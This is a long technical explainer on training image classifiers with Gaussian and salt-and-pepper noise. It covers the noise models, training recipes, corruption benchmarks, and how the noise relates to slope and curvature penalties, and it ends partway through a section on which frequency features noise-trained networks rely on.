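# Training vision models with Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise

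## What are Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, and how are they used in training?

Noise training, also called noise injection or noise augmentation, is a method for making image classifiers less sensitive to disturbances in their input. During training, a program adds random noise to the pixels of some or all of the images but keeps their labels, so a speckled photograph of a frog is still labeled as a frog. The two classic types of noise come from signal processing. Gaussian noise changes every pixel value by a small random amount. Salt-and-pepper noise, or impulse noise, leaves most pixels unchanged and turns the others pure black or pure white.

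Models are trained on noisy images because classifiers trained only on clean photographs can fail on noise that would hardly trouble a person. Hendrycks and Dietterich report in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) that Hosseini and colleagues used impulse noise in 2017 to make Google's commercial image-recognition service fail.

### Images and classifiers

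A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 1,024 pixels, each with three values, or channels, for red, green and blue, which makes 3,072 numbers. Much of the research on noise uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 labelled images of this size in ten classes, such as planes, cats, frogs and ships. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these values so that 0 is the darkest and 1 the brightest. A change of 0.1 on the rescaled range is about 25 steps in the file.

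A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a probability for each class. Its behaviour depends on its weights, and a modern network has millions of them. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The program runs the classifier on a small batch of labelled images and computes the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct labels low probabilities. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. A run often takes dozens of epochs, so the classifier processes each image many times.

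### The two noises

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every value in the list:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + nᵢ, with nᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here xᵢ is the original value, x̃ᵢ is the noisy one, and N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which sets the strength of the noise. About two thirds of the nudges are smaller than σ, and about 95% are smaller than 2σ. Neighbouring pixels get unrelated nudges. The noise imitates the electronic noise that a camera's circuitry adds when it reads out the sensor, which is most visible in dim light. Real sensor noise doesn't fit this model exactly, partly because it varies with brightness.

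Salt-and-pepper noise has a strength p, the probability that a value is lost:

x̃ᵢ = 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, and xᵢ with probability 1 − p

*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) uses salt-and-pepper noise in which salt (white) and pepper (black) are equally likely. The paper relates this noise to malfunctioning sensors and bit errors in transmission. The simplest case is a dead pixel that always reads black.

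Gaussian noise makes every pixel's value imprecise, while salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels unchanged and erases the original values of the rest. Those lost values can be inferred only from the surrounding pixels. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) made the same point in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* about networks that repair images, which can fill in lost values only by learning how pixels depend on one another.

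The two types of noise also differ in their average effect. Gaussian noise raises a value as often as it lowers it, while salt-and-pepper noise shifts a value x by p(½ − x) on average, which lowers bright values and raises dark ones. At p = 0.1, a value of 0.9 falls by 0.04 on average, though any single value either becomes 0 or 1 or stays the same.

Two studies that both report salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1 can train on rather different images, because the program can make its random choice once per pixel or once per channel. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues write their formula in terms of pixel locations, and a location that turns wholly black or white loses all three of its channels. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, draw separately for each channel value, so a pixel can lose its red value and keep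 its green and blue, which produces coloured specks. With p = 0.1 on a 32 × 32 image, the per-pixel version replaces all three channels in about 102 of the 1,024 pixels. The per-channel version alters about 277 pixels, since each has a 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% chance of losing at least one channel, but it replaces all three channels in only about one pixel per image.

### Comparing their size

σ and p are not on a common scale, so it is worth working out how far each noise moves an image. The usual measure is Euclidean distance: square the change in each value, add up the squares and take the square root.

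In a uniformly mid-grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, all 3,072 values are 0.5. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes each value by an amount whose square averages σ² = 0.01. The squares add up to about 30.7, so the Euclidean distance between the original and noisy images is about 5.5. Salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1 changes about 307 of the values by exactly 0.5 each. The sum of squares is then about 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 76.8, and the distance is about 8.8. Whether the noise hits a pixel's channels together or separately does not affect this sum on average. Gaussian noise would need σ ≈ 0.16 to produce the same distance. When σ and p are both 0.1, salt-and-pepper noise therefore disturbs this image more than Gaussian noise does, though it changes only about a tenth of the values.

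How far the noise moves an image depends on the image. In Wiemann and colleagues' analysis, the expected squared change when a value x is replaced is ½ − x + x². This is smallest at mid-grey and doubles to 0.5 for black or white. On an entirely black image, salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1 therefore moves the image a distance of about 12.4. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves it only about 3.9, because values cannot fall below zero and half of the changes have no effect.

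This matters when a study compares the two noises. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained at three levels of each. They took the salt-and-pepper levels from earlier work and chose the Gaussian levels in preliminary experiments, aiming for images that looked about equally degraded. The distances below are for a mid-grey image, before pixel values are limited to their allowed range.

| Level | Gaussian σ | Distance | Salt-and-pepper p | Distance | Gaussian σ with the same distance |
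|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.05 | 6.2 | 0.11 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 16.6 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 0.16 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 0.22 |

The mild levels match well. At the strong level, Gaussian noise changes the image more than twice as much, and the change is still about 20 even if the program clips values to the valid range. If one "strong" noise does more damage than the other, the cause could therefore be the size of the change rather than the type of noise. Akbiyik (2023), in *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, tried to remove this confusion by setting different noises to common levels of structural similarity, a score that compares two images by brightness, contrast and local pattern instead of pixel by pixel. This score seems closer to what a viewer notices, but a different measure would pair different values of σ and p.

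### The training loop

Noise training changes ordinary training in only a few places. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Choose which of the images will get noise. Their fraction is the noisy share.
3. Set the noise strength, either to one fixed value or to a new random draw.
4. Draw fresh random noise for each chosen image and apply it.
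5. Clip the result to the valid range: anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
6. Run the batch through the classifier, compute the loss against the original labels and update the weights.

Salt-and-pepper noise always keeps pixels within the valid range, so clipping (step 5) matters only for Gaussian noise. At a pure black pixel, clipping removes all the negative noise values, so the noise no longer averages zero and makes the pixel slightly brighter, by 0.04 on average when σ = 0.1.

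For Gaussian noise, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, put the goal in one line. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ [ L( f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y ) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The training objective is the loss L between the classifier's output on the noisy, clipped image and the true label y, averaged first over all the noise that could be added to the image and then over all images. No program can compute the average over noise exactly, but drawing new noise in every epoch approximates it.

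Keeping the label in step 6 assumes that slightly different inputs should give about the same output. Reed and Marks (1999) describe this as a smoothness assumption in *Heuristics for Improving Generalization*, a chapter of their textbook on neural networks. The assumption is hard to dispute for weak noise on photographs, but it becomes less plausible as the noise grows. At p = 1 nothing of the picture is left, so the label no longer describes the input and the network has to memorise it. Wiemann and colleagues used values of p up to 0.65.

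Recipes differ most in steps 2 and 3. Rusak and colleagues put noise on half of each batch, to protect accuracy on clean images, and either fix σ or draw it from a small set of values. They contrast this with Ford and colleagues (2019), who put noise on every image but drew σ uniformly between zero and a maximum, so some images got almost none. Rusak and colleagues also fine-tuned a network already trained on the task, while Ford and colleagues trained one from scratch. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues varied the share of noisy images, testing nine settings from 0 to 100%. In their main experiments, Wiemann and colleagues add noise to every image for one epoch in every five and leave the other epochs clean. Akbiyik observes that there is no widely accepted procedure, as these four recipes illustrate. Two results reported as "Gaussian noise training" may therefore differ largely because of other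 choices in the training setup.

In step 4, the program can either draw new noise each time an image comes up or make noisy copies once, store them and train on the stored files. Reed and Marks explain in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs* (1999) that drawing new noise is better because the network never sees exactly the same input twice, so it cannot simply memorise the training data. With stored copies, a large network can in principle memorise each one, including the noise.

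Stored copies can still help, at least on small problems. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, tested them around 1990 on an artificial task with two classes and four input values. Their network had 44 adjustable weights and, in the hardest case, only 44 training examples, so it was at high risk of memorising them. Training on ten noisy copies of each example cut the average error rate from 28.1% to 18.9%, compared with 11.6% for the best possible classifier. With 176 original examples, the error fell from 21.0% to 14.5%. They chose the size of the noise with a procedure that holds out part of the data, and warned against picking it blindly. That warning has held up well, although their task was much simpler than classifying photographs.

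### From better generalisation to robustness

Koistinen and Holmstrom tested their networks on examples without added noise, as was typical around 1990. Researchers then had little data and wanted networks that did well on new examples of the same kind, and adding noise was an easy way to get more out of a small training set. The later paper *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* credits Sietsma and Dow (1991) with proposing to corrupt inputs to reduce overfitting. Vincent and colleagues trace training with noisy inputs to two papers from 1988. In 1992, Matsuoka gave a mathematical explanation of why it works, and in 1995 Bishop related it to a standard penalty on functions that change too abruptly.

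In 2008 Vincent and his co-workers introduced the denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a corrupted input and has to reproduce the clean original, so the task needs no class labels. The aim was to learn features that a classifier could then build on. In their 2010 paper they used Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise with equal chances of black and white, and a third corruption that sets randomly chosen values to zero. They drew a new corruption each time an example came up, as most noise training does today.

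Robustness to noise later became a main research goal in its own right, when networks were very accurate on clean photographs but still poor on damaged ones. Researchers needed a shared test to study this gap, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied one in 2019.

### Measuring the result

"Accuracy" can mean several things here, and a noise-trained model may gain on one measure and lose on another.

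Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test images that the classifier f labels correctly, or the probability P(f(x) = y) for a random test image x with label y. Corruption robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it, is the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over a set of corruptions c, such as noise, blur and fog, that don't depend on the classifier. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that remains when an attacker looks for the most damaging change δ to each image, within a size limit ‖δ‖ < b. The distances worked out above therefore don't fully describe a test, because a random change of length 5.5 tests the classifier very differently from a change of the same length chosen by an attacker.

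Hendrycks and Dietterich built their main benchmark, ImageNet-C, from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each, 75 versions in all:

- noise: Gaussian, shot (the graininess that comes from light arriving in discrete packets) and impulse, which they describe as a colour analogue of salt-and-pepper noise
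- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C is the smaller counterpart of ImageNet-C. On the dataset's release page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich explain that each corruption file begins with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5. The ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the "Gaussian noise" images are slightly altered by compression. The benchmark's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, strongly recommends using these stored files rather than recomputing the corruptions, so that everyone tests on identical images.

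The summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For one corruption type c, add up the model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E stands for the model's error rates and A for AlexNet's. The division keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The mCE is the average of the 15 results, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Studies on CIFAR-10-C often skip the division and report a plain average error.

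ResNet-50, a later network that researchers have used to test many robustness methods, has an mCE of 76.7 with ordinary clean training. That is better than AlexNet's score, but ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a second score that subtracts each model's clean error first, so that it measures only how much worse the model gets under corruption. ResNet-50 scores 105 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. A lower mCE is therefore a sign of greater robustness only between models with similar clean accuracy.

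Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen. They allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, and supply four extra corruptions for tuning, one of which is a type of noise. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions and is similar to two others, so a model trained with it has an advantage on all three. Rusak and colleagues also took their candidate values of σ from a set inspired by the noise levels in ImageNet-C. To address the overlap, they also reported accuracy separately on the non-noise corruptions.

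The separate figure is worth looking for because the noise types alone can change the mCE substantially. ResNet-50's corruption errors on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are 80, 82 and 83. A training method that halved those errors without improving results on blur, weather or compression would still lower the mCE from 76.7 to about 68.5.

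## What does added noise do to the training objective?

Training with noise changes only the input images, not the loss formula. However, the loss on a noisy image, averaged over the noise, equals the loss on the clean image plus extra terms, which gradient descent also lowers. These terms can be derived exactly for a linear model with a few lines of algebra, but they can only be approximated for a deep network, and the approximations can be poor at the noise strengths used in practice.

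### The exact case: a linear model

Take a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, f(x) = w·x, with squared error (f(x) − y)² as its loss. Gaussian noise n changes the output by w·n, which has mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The average loss is therefore

E[(w·(x + n) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

The equation holds for any σ, as long as the program doesn't clip the pixel values. Its right-hand side is the objective of ridge regression, a standard statistical method that keeps weights small by penalizing their squares. The penalty makes sense here because large weights make a linear model sensitive to pixel noise.

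The penalty is the same for every weight, but it shrinks the weights on low-variance patterns more. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes input noise as adding σ² to the variance of the data in every direction. If the patterns in the training images vary independently, ridge regression multiplies the weight on a pattern with variance v by v/(v + σ²). With σ = 0.1, a pattern with variance 1 loses about 1% of its weight, while a pattern with variance 0.01 loses half, however well it predicts the label.

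Salt-and-pepper noise needs a more general formula. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, derived one for linear models under any random alteration of the input. When the noise hits each value independently, it becomes

E[(w·x̃ − y)²] = (w·μ − y)² + Σᵢ wᵢ² Var(x̃ᵢ)

Here μ is the average noisy image. For salt-and-pepper noise with strength p, drawn separately for each value,

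μᵢ = xᵢ + p(½ − xᵢ) and Var(x̃ᵢ) = p/4 + p(1 − p)(xᵢ − ½)²

With salt-and-pepper noise, the average noisy image is a copy of the original faded towards mid-grey. The variance of each noisy pixel is smallest where the original is mid-grey and largest where it is black or white.

A three-pixel image shows both effects. Let x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and w = (1, 2, −1), so the model's output is 1.8. A target of either 2.0 or 1.6 gives a clean loss of 0.04. With σ = 0.1, Gaussian noise adds 0.01 × (1 + 4 + 1) = 0.06 to the loss. With p = 0.1, salt-and-pepper noise fades the image to (0.86, 0.5, 0.14), which lowers the output to 1.72.

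| Part of the average loss | Gaussian, either target | Salt-and-pepper, target 2.0 | Salt-and-pepper, target 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Effect of fading | 0 | +0.038 | −0.026 |
| Variance penalty | +0.060 | +0.179 | +0.179 |
| Total | 0.100 | 0.257 | 0.193 |

The variance penalty is three times as large for salt-and-pepper noise as for Gaussian noise, mainly because salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.1 changes the image more. Gaussian noise that changed this image by the same distance (σ ≈ 0.19) would add a penalty of 0.214.

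Fading behaves differently from a penalty. It raises the loss when the output was already too low and reduces it when the output was too high. A linear model with an adjustable constant can also cancel it completely, by dividing its weights by 1 − p and shifting the constant. At p = 0.1 this makes the weights 11% larger, which is the opposite of what a penalty on sensitivity would do. The variance penalty then remains, and per squared weight of the corrected model it comes to

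p / (4(1 − p)²) + (xᵢ − ½)² p / (1 − p)

Lin and colleagues found that a rescaled relative of salt-and-pepper noise adds a penalty with the same two parts. One is constant, as with Gaussian noise, and the other grows with the size of the pixel values. They also studied alterations that shift the average input. Such a shift can do real harm when a model predicts a number, but under fairly mild conditions it has little effect when the model picks a class. For example, if training doubles every input, the fitted weights are half as large and every predicted class stays the same.

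### Gaussian noise in a general network

A deep network isn't linear, so the usual approach is a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near a clean image by its slope and curvature there. For a change δ in the pixels,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L + ½ δᵀHδ

The input gradient ∇L holds the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how those rates themselves change. Gaussian noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so the gradient term averages to zero. The noise in different pixels is unrelated, so only the diagonal of H survives:

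E[L(x + n)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Tr(H)

The trace Tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is the total curvature of the loss along the individual pixel values. If the loss curves upwards around an image, random steps raise it on average. But the trace can also be negative, so this formula isn't yet a penalty.

Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, split the trace for a network with one output and squared error:

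(σ²/2) Tr(H) = σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) Tr(H_f)

The term σ²‖∇f‖² penalizes the squared slope of the output. In a linear model the slope is w, so this is the ridge penalty again. The other term multiplies the residual f(x) − y, the model's error, by the curvature of the output. It arises because noise shifts the average output of a curved function, which reduces or increases the error depending on which side of the target the output lies. Rifai and colleagues considered this term undesirable. Where the output is too low on average, the term lowers the loss without limit as upward curvature increases.

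Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, gave the argument for dropping the term that contains the residual. Without noise, a sufficiently flexible network trained on plenty of data reaches its lowest squared error when its output at each x is the average of the targets there. Weak noise changes that best output only by an amount of order σ², so the average residual at the new minimum is also of order σ². Since the term is already multiplied by σ², it shrinks to order σ⁴, even if individual residuals are large, provided they cancel on average. This leaves the penalty on squared slopes, a form of Tikhonov regularization. With several outputs, the penalty sums the squares of all entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of each output's rate of change with respect to each pixel value.

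The argument has a small gap, because a term that is zero at a minimum can still move that minimum if its slope there is not zero. Suppose a single input x is spread evenly over a long interval and the target is x². The function that minimises the squared error under noise is x² + σ², whereas minimising the clean error plus the slope penalty σ²f′² gives x² + 2σ². Both methods smooth the curve by raising its bottom, but the penalty raises it twice as much. Bishop's theorem therefore gives the right type of smoothing, but not necessarily the exact amount.

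Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) observed in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that training with noise replaces the target function by its convolution with the noise density, so the network learns a local average of the target around each point. This older description gives the right answer for the x² example, since averaging x² over Gaussian noise gives exactly x² + σ². It doesn't require the noise to be weak. It also explains why training with noise needs many more presentations of each example, since the noise has to be averaged out.

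Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and not on squared error. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the matching penalty. For noise at the input alone it is

(σ²/2) Tr(JᵀMJ), with M = diag(q) − qqᵀ

J is the Jacobian of the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into class probabilities q. M depends on the probabilities and not on the label, and the penalty is never negative. With two classes, M reduces to a factor of q(1 − q) that multiplies the squared slope of the difference between the two scores. This factor is 0.25 when the classes are equally probable and about 0.01 when one class has a probability of 99%. The penalty therefore falls mostly on images that the network classifies with low confidence, and slopes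 can stay steep with little penalty where confidence is high.

Recent papers mostly adapt Bishop's argument to modern networks and make its conditions more precise. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) applies it to networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Each residual is then close to zero, and the penalty favours functions that are flat around each training image. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which studies brain recordings rather than images, adds that the approximation improves as training converges, because the factor multiplying the unwanted curvature term shrinks toward zero. The curvature term can still matter early in training.

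The argument isn't needed for networks built from ReLU units, which many image classifiers use. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the network is piecewise linear. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) points out that the network's outputs therefore have zero second derivatives almost everywhere, and the unwanted term disappears whatever the residuals are. The paper uses a smoother kind of unit instead, to keep the curvature penalty.

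*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) considers an objective without the residual, which trains a network to keep its output on a noisy input close to its output on the clean one. This comparison uses no labels, and a first-order expansion leads directly to a penalty on the Jacobian. With labels, the penalty also depends on the task. *Noise & pattern* (2025) notes that pushing the Jacobian towards zero suits classification, because small changes in the pixels shouldn't change the class. A network that has to reproduce its input needs a Jacobian close to the identity instead.

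### Salt-and-pepper noise in a general network

Salt-and-pepper noise has a non-zero mean, so the gradient term survives. Wiemann and colleagues give the expansion as

E[L(x̃)] ≈ L(x) + p Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ) ∂L/∂xᵢ + (p/2) Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²) Hᵢᵢ

The middle term is the first-order effect of fading the image towards grey. It is zero at mid-grey pixels and largest at black and white ones. The last term resembles the Gaussian curvature term, except that its weight rises from p/8 at mid-grey pixels to p/4 at black or white ones.

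Wiemann and colleagues' expansion is sound, but it doesn't imply their conclusion that salt-and-pepper noise regularises the Jacobian while Gaussian noise penalises curvature. They call the middle term Jacobian regularisation, and they use the contrast to interpret how the two noises change a network's behaviour.

The trouble starts with the sign of the middle term. In the three-pixel example it equals +0.032 for the target 2.0 and −0.032 for the target 1.6, although the model and its slopes are the same in both cases. To get from this signed quantity to the size of the gradient, Wiemann and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which provides an upper bound:

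(½ − x)·∇L ≤ ‖½ − x‖ ‖∇L‖

Training lowers the term itself, not the bound on its size. A small gradient keeps the term close to zero, but if the loss falls as the image fades, a large gradient can make the term very negative. As in the linear model, training may increase a network's weights in response to fading.

Bishop's reasoning weakens the contrast further. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the residual times the slope of the output. Near a good fit, where the theory works best, the residuals average out to about zero, so the middle term, labelled "Jacobian", is also about zero. For a linear model with an adjustable constant, that term is exactly zero over the training set at the best clean fit. Near a good fit, the term labelled "curvature" also becomes a penalty on squared slopes, so it penalises the Jacobian for both Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise.

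Salt-and-pepper noise still differs from Gaussian noise in two ways. It trains the network partly on low-contrast images, and it penalises slopes at black and white pixels up to twice as heavily as at grey ones. Gaussian noise also lowers contrast if the program clips pixel values. At a black pixel, clipped Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average value by 0.04, compared with 0.05 for salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1. Clipping has hardly any effect on pixels that aren't close to black or white. The derivation doesn't explain the error rates that Wiemann and colleagues measured for their schedule of alternating clean and noisy epochs, but it doesn't contradict them either.

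### Where the small-noise picture fails

The expansion uses only the slope and curvature at the clean image, so it works when the noise is too weak to move the image to where the slope and curvature are different. Confident classifiers easily violate this condition. For example, a two-class model with a linear score and a weight vector of length ‖w‖ = 20 might give an image a score of 4 in favour of the correct class, which makes the clean cross-entropy 0.018. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 gives the score a standard deviation of 2, and the expansion predicts that the average loss will rise by 0.035. The true rise is 0.068, almost twice as much, because the noise often pushes the score down from 4, where the loss is nearly flat, to where the loss is much steeper than the curvature at the clean image would predict.

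The Taylor approximation fails more abruptly for ReLU networks. A unit whose input is −0.05 outputs zero, and all its derivatives at that point are zero, so a Taylor expansion of any order predicts that noise has no effect on it. But with noise of standard deviation 0.1 at its input, the unit often switches on, and its average output is about 0.02. A ReLU network's curvature is all at the kinks between its linear pieces, so derivatives taken at a point inside one piece miss it.

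Reducing σ improves the approximation for Gaussian noise because every change gets smaller, but reducing p only makes salt-and-pepper changes rarer. A pixel that goes from black to white still changes by the full range, and the expansion is as inaccurate for that change at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.1. The expansion is exact for such changes only if the loss is exactly quadratic in the pixels, as with the squared error of a linear model.

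The formula above also leaves out terms that link pairs of pixels. These terms are proportional to p². Wiemann and colleagues trained with p up to 0.65 but argue that the terms vanish on average for large enough batches. Larger batches don't remove them, because fading moves all the pixels systematically and the pair terms are part of the average itself. In the three-pixel example they are small, at 0.003 against a diagonal term of 0.182 when p = 0.1, and 0.135 against 1.18 when p = 0.65. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and over nine million ordered pairs. If a linear model weights every value equally and the image is entirely black, the omitted terms at p = 0.1 are about 150 times as large as the ones in the formula. This case is extreme, because the pair terms partly cancel when an image mixes light and dark, but it shows that a small p² isn't enough to justify dropping them.

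Some theory manages without weak noise. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied a two-layer network in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. They gave each training example ℓ noisy copies. As ℓ grows, training approaches ordinary clean training with two modifications: a different activation function in the first layer and a weighted ridge penalty on the second. This has the same structure as the linear result. For squared error and any model whatsoever,

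E[(f(x̃) − y)²] = (E[f(x̃)] − y)² + Var(f(x̃))

Training with added noise fits the network's average output to the target and penalizes the variance around that average. In simulations with noise as strong as the data, the network trained on 180 noisy copies of each example performed almost exactly as the limiting formula predicted. The inputs were random Gaussian vectors, not photographs, and the analysis depends on a conjecture that Dhifallah and Lu supported with simulations but did not prove.

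In their model, the number of copies also affects where the test error peaks. With clean training, it peaks when the network has about as many adjustable weights as there are examples, just enough to memorise them. With ℓ copies, the peak moves to about ℓ times as many weights, and the error falls for networks below that size. This fits the earlier advice to draw fresh noise each time an image is used, which amounts to a very large ℓ.

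### Can an explicit penalty replace the noise?

If training with noise were only equivalent to a slope penalty, one could add the penalty to the loss and train on clean images. Bishop proposed this as a practical alternative. In a second paper from the same year, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop (1995) recommended explicit regularisation over training with noise for most applications.

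Early tests on clean images supported swapping Gaussian noise for a Jacobian penalty. Rifai and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The plain network misclassified 1.82% of them. Gaussian noise reduced the error to 1.33% and a Jacobian penalty to 1.31%, a difference of two images. Using both together gave 1.19%. If the methods were fully interchangeable, combining them should add little to a well-tuned version of either, so this result hints at a difference, though the gain is only a dozen images. Rifai and colleagues also described how the two could differ. A Jacobian penalty flattens the function only at the training point itself, while noise samples the neighbourhood around it, so a very flexible network trained with the penalty could be flat at that point and steep right beside it.

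Camuto and colleagues compared full training runs with noise added to the input and every hidden layer to runs on clean data with their penalty. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the test loss followed nearly the same course in both cases, for four-layer networks and for small convolutional ones. In networks with 256 units per layer, the penalty was larger than all the omitted terms combined at the start of training and over the first 100 steps. This is good evidence for the theory in small, smooth networks early in training. It is little evidence about robustness, because the comparison used the loss on ordinary test images.

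In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested robustness directly. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, tuned the strength of each method, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The last two columns below give average accuracy on the three noise corruptions and on the other twelve.

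| Training | Clean accuracy | All 15 corruptions | Three noises | Other twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 93.4% | 78.3% | 69.6% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on all images (σ = 0.05) | 92.5% | 80.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images (σ = 0.1) | 93.2% | 85.0% | 89.8% | 83.9% |

The gradient regularisation penalty recovers about a third of the overall gain from the better noise recipe. It recovers a little under half of the gain on the noise corruptions and about a tenth on the rest. Kireev and colleagues conclude that gradient regularisation can't explain the benefit of Gaussian noise, even though the two are equivalent for small enough σ.

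The experiment is an imperfect test of Bishop's penalty because Kireev and colleagues penalised the squared gradient of the loss, a method Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1992, while Bishop's penalty concerns the slopes of the outputs. The difference is largest on images that the network already classifies well. In a two-class problem with 99% probability on the correct class, the loss-gradient penalty multiplies the squared slope of the score by 0.01² = 0.0001, while the penalty derived from noise multiplies it by about 0.0099, about a hundred times as much. Tuning the penalty's overall strength can't correct for this difference, because the ratio changes from image to image. A Jacobian penalty might therefore have come closer to noise training than the one in the table.

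It would probably still have fallen short, because the noise in these runs was not small. It moved each image by a distance of about 2.8 at σ = 0.05 and 5.5 at σ = 0.1. Kireev and colleagues also measured the average loss of their networks on 1,000 test images while increasing the test noise from zero. For the network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image, the loss fell at first and was lowest just below σ = 0.05. Under the small-noise formula, the loss can fall as noise increases only if its average curvature around the clean images is negative. A penalty on squared slopes is never negative, so it cannot describe this network. Training had lowered the loss at the distance where the noisy images lay but left it higher at the clean images.

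## Which image features does a noise-trained network stop using?

Training with Gaussian noise makes a network rely less on fine texture and more on coarse structure. The linear model from the previous section suggests that this happens because noise shrinks the weights on low-variance patterns most, and in photographs the fine patterns vary least. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea in experiments that support most of it but include a clear counterexample.

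### Coarse and fine patterns

Any image is a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of parallel stripes in which brightness rises and falls smoothly, and its spatial frequency is the number of stripes per pixel. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, write the value of one wave at pixel (x, y) as

U(x, y) = A cos(2πf (x, y)·k̂ − φ)

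Here f is the frequency, k̂ is the direction in which brightness varies, φ shifts the stripes sideways and A sets their strength. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains. Low frequencies hold broad shading and large shapes, and high frequencies hold details such as fur and grain.

The waves that make up a natural image get weaker roughly in inverse proportion to their frequency. Jang, McCormack and Tong call this the 1/F spectrum in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (2021). Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency, so engineers call it white noise.

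The ridge-regression factor v/(v + σ²) from the previous section shows how much more weight fine waves lose than coarse ones. Suppose a wave that repeats once across a 32-pixel image has variance 1. A wave that repeats ten times then has a tenth of the amplitude, so its variance is 0.01.

| Repeats across the image | Variance | Weight kept at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 86% |
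| 10 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 28% |

Deep networks don't follow this formula exactly, but the finest detail is still the first to become unreadable to them at a given noise strength.

Yin and colleagues' argument concerns Gaussian noise, but most of it also applies to salt-and-pepper noise. When a program draws salt-and-pepper noise separately for each value, its random part also has equal average strength at all frequencies. The exception is the fading towards grey. This loss of contrast has the same mix of frequencies as the image's differences from mid-grey.

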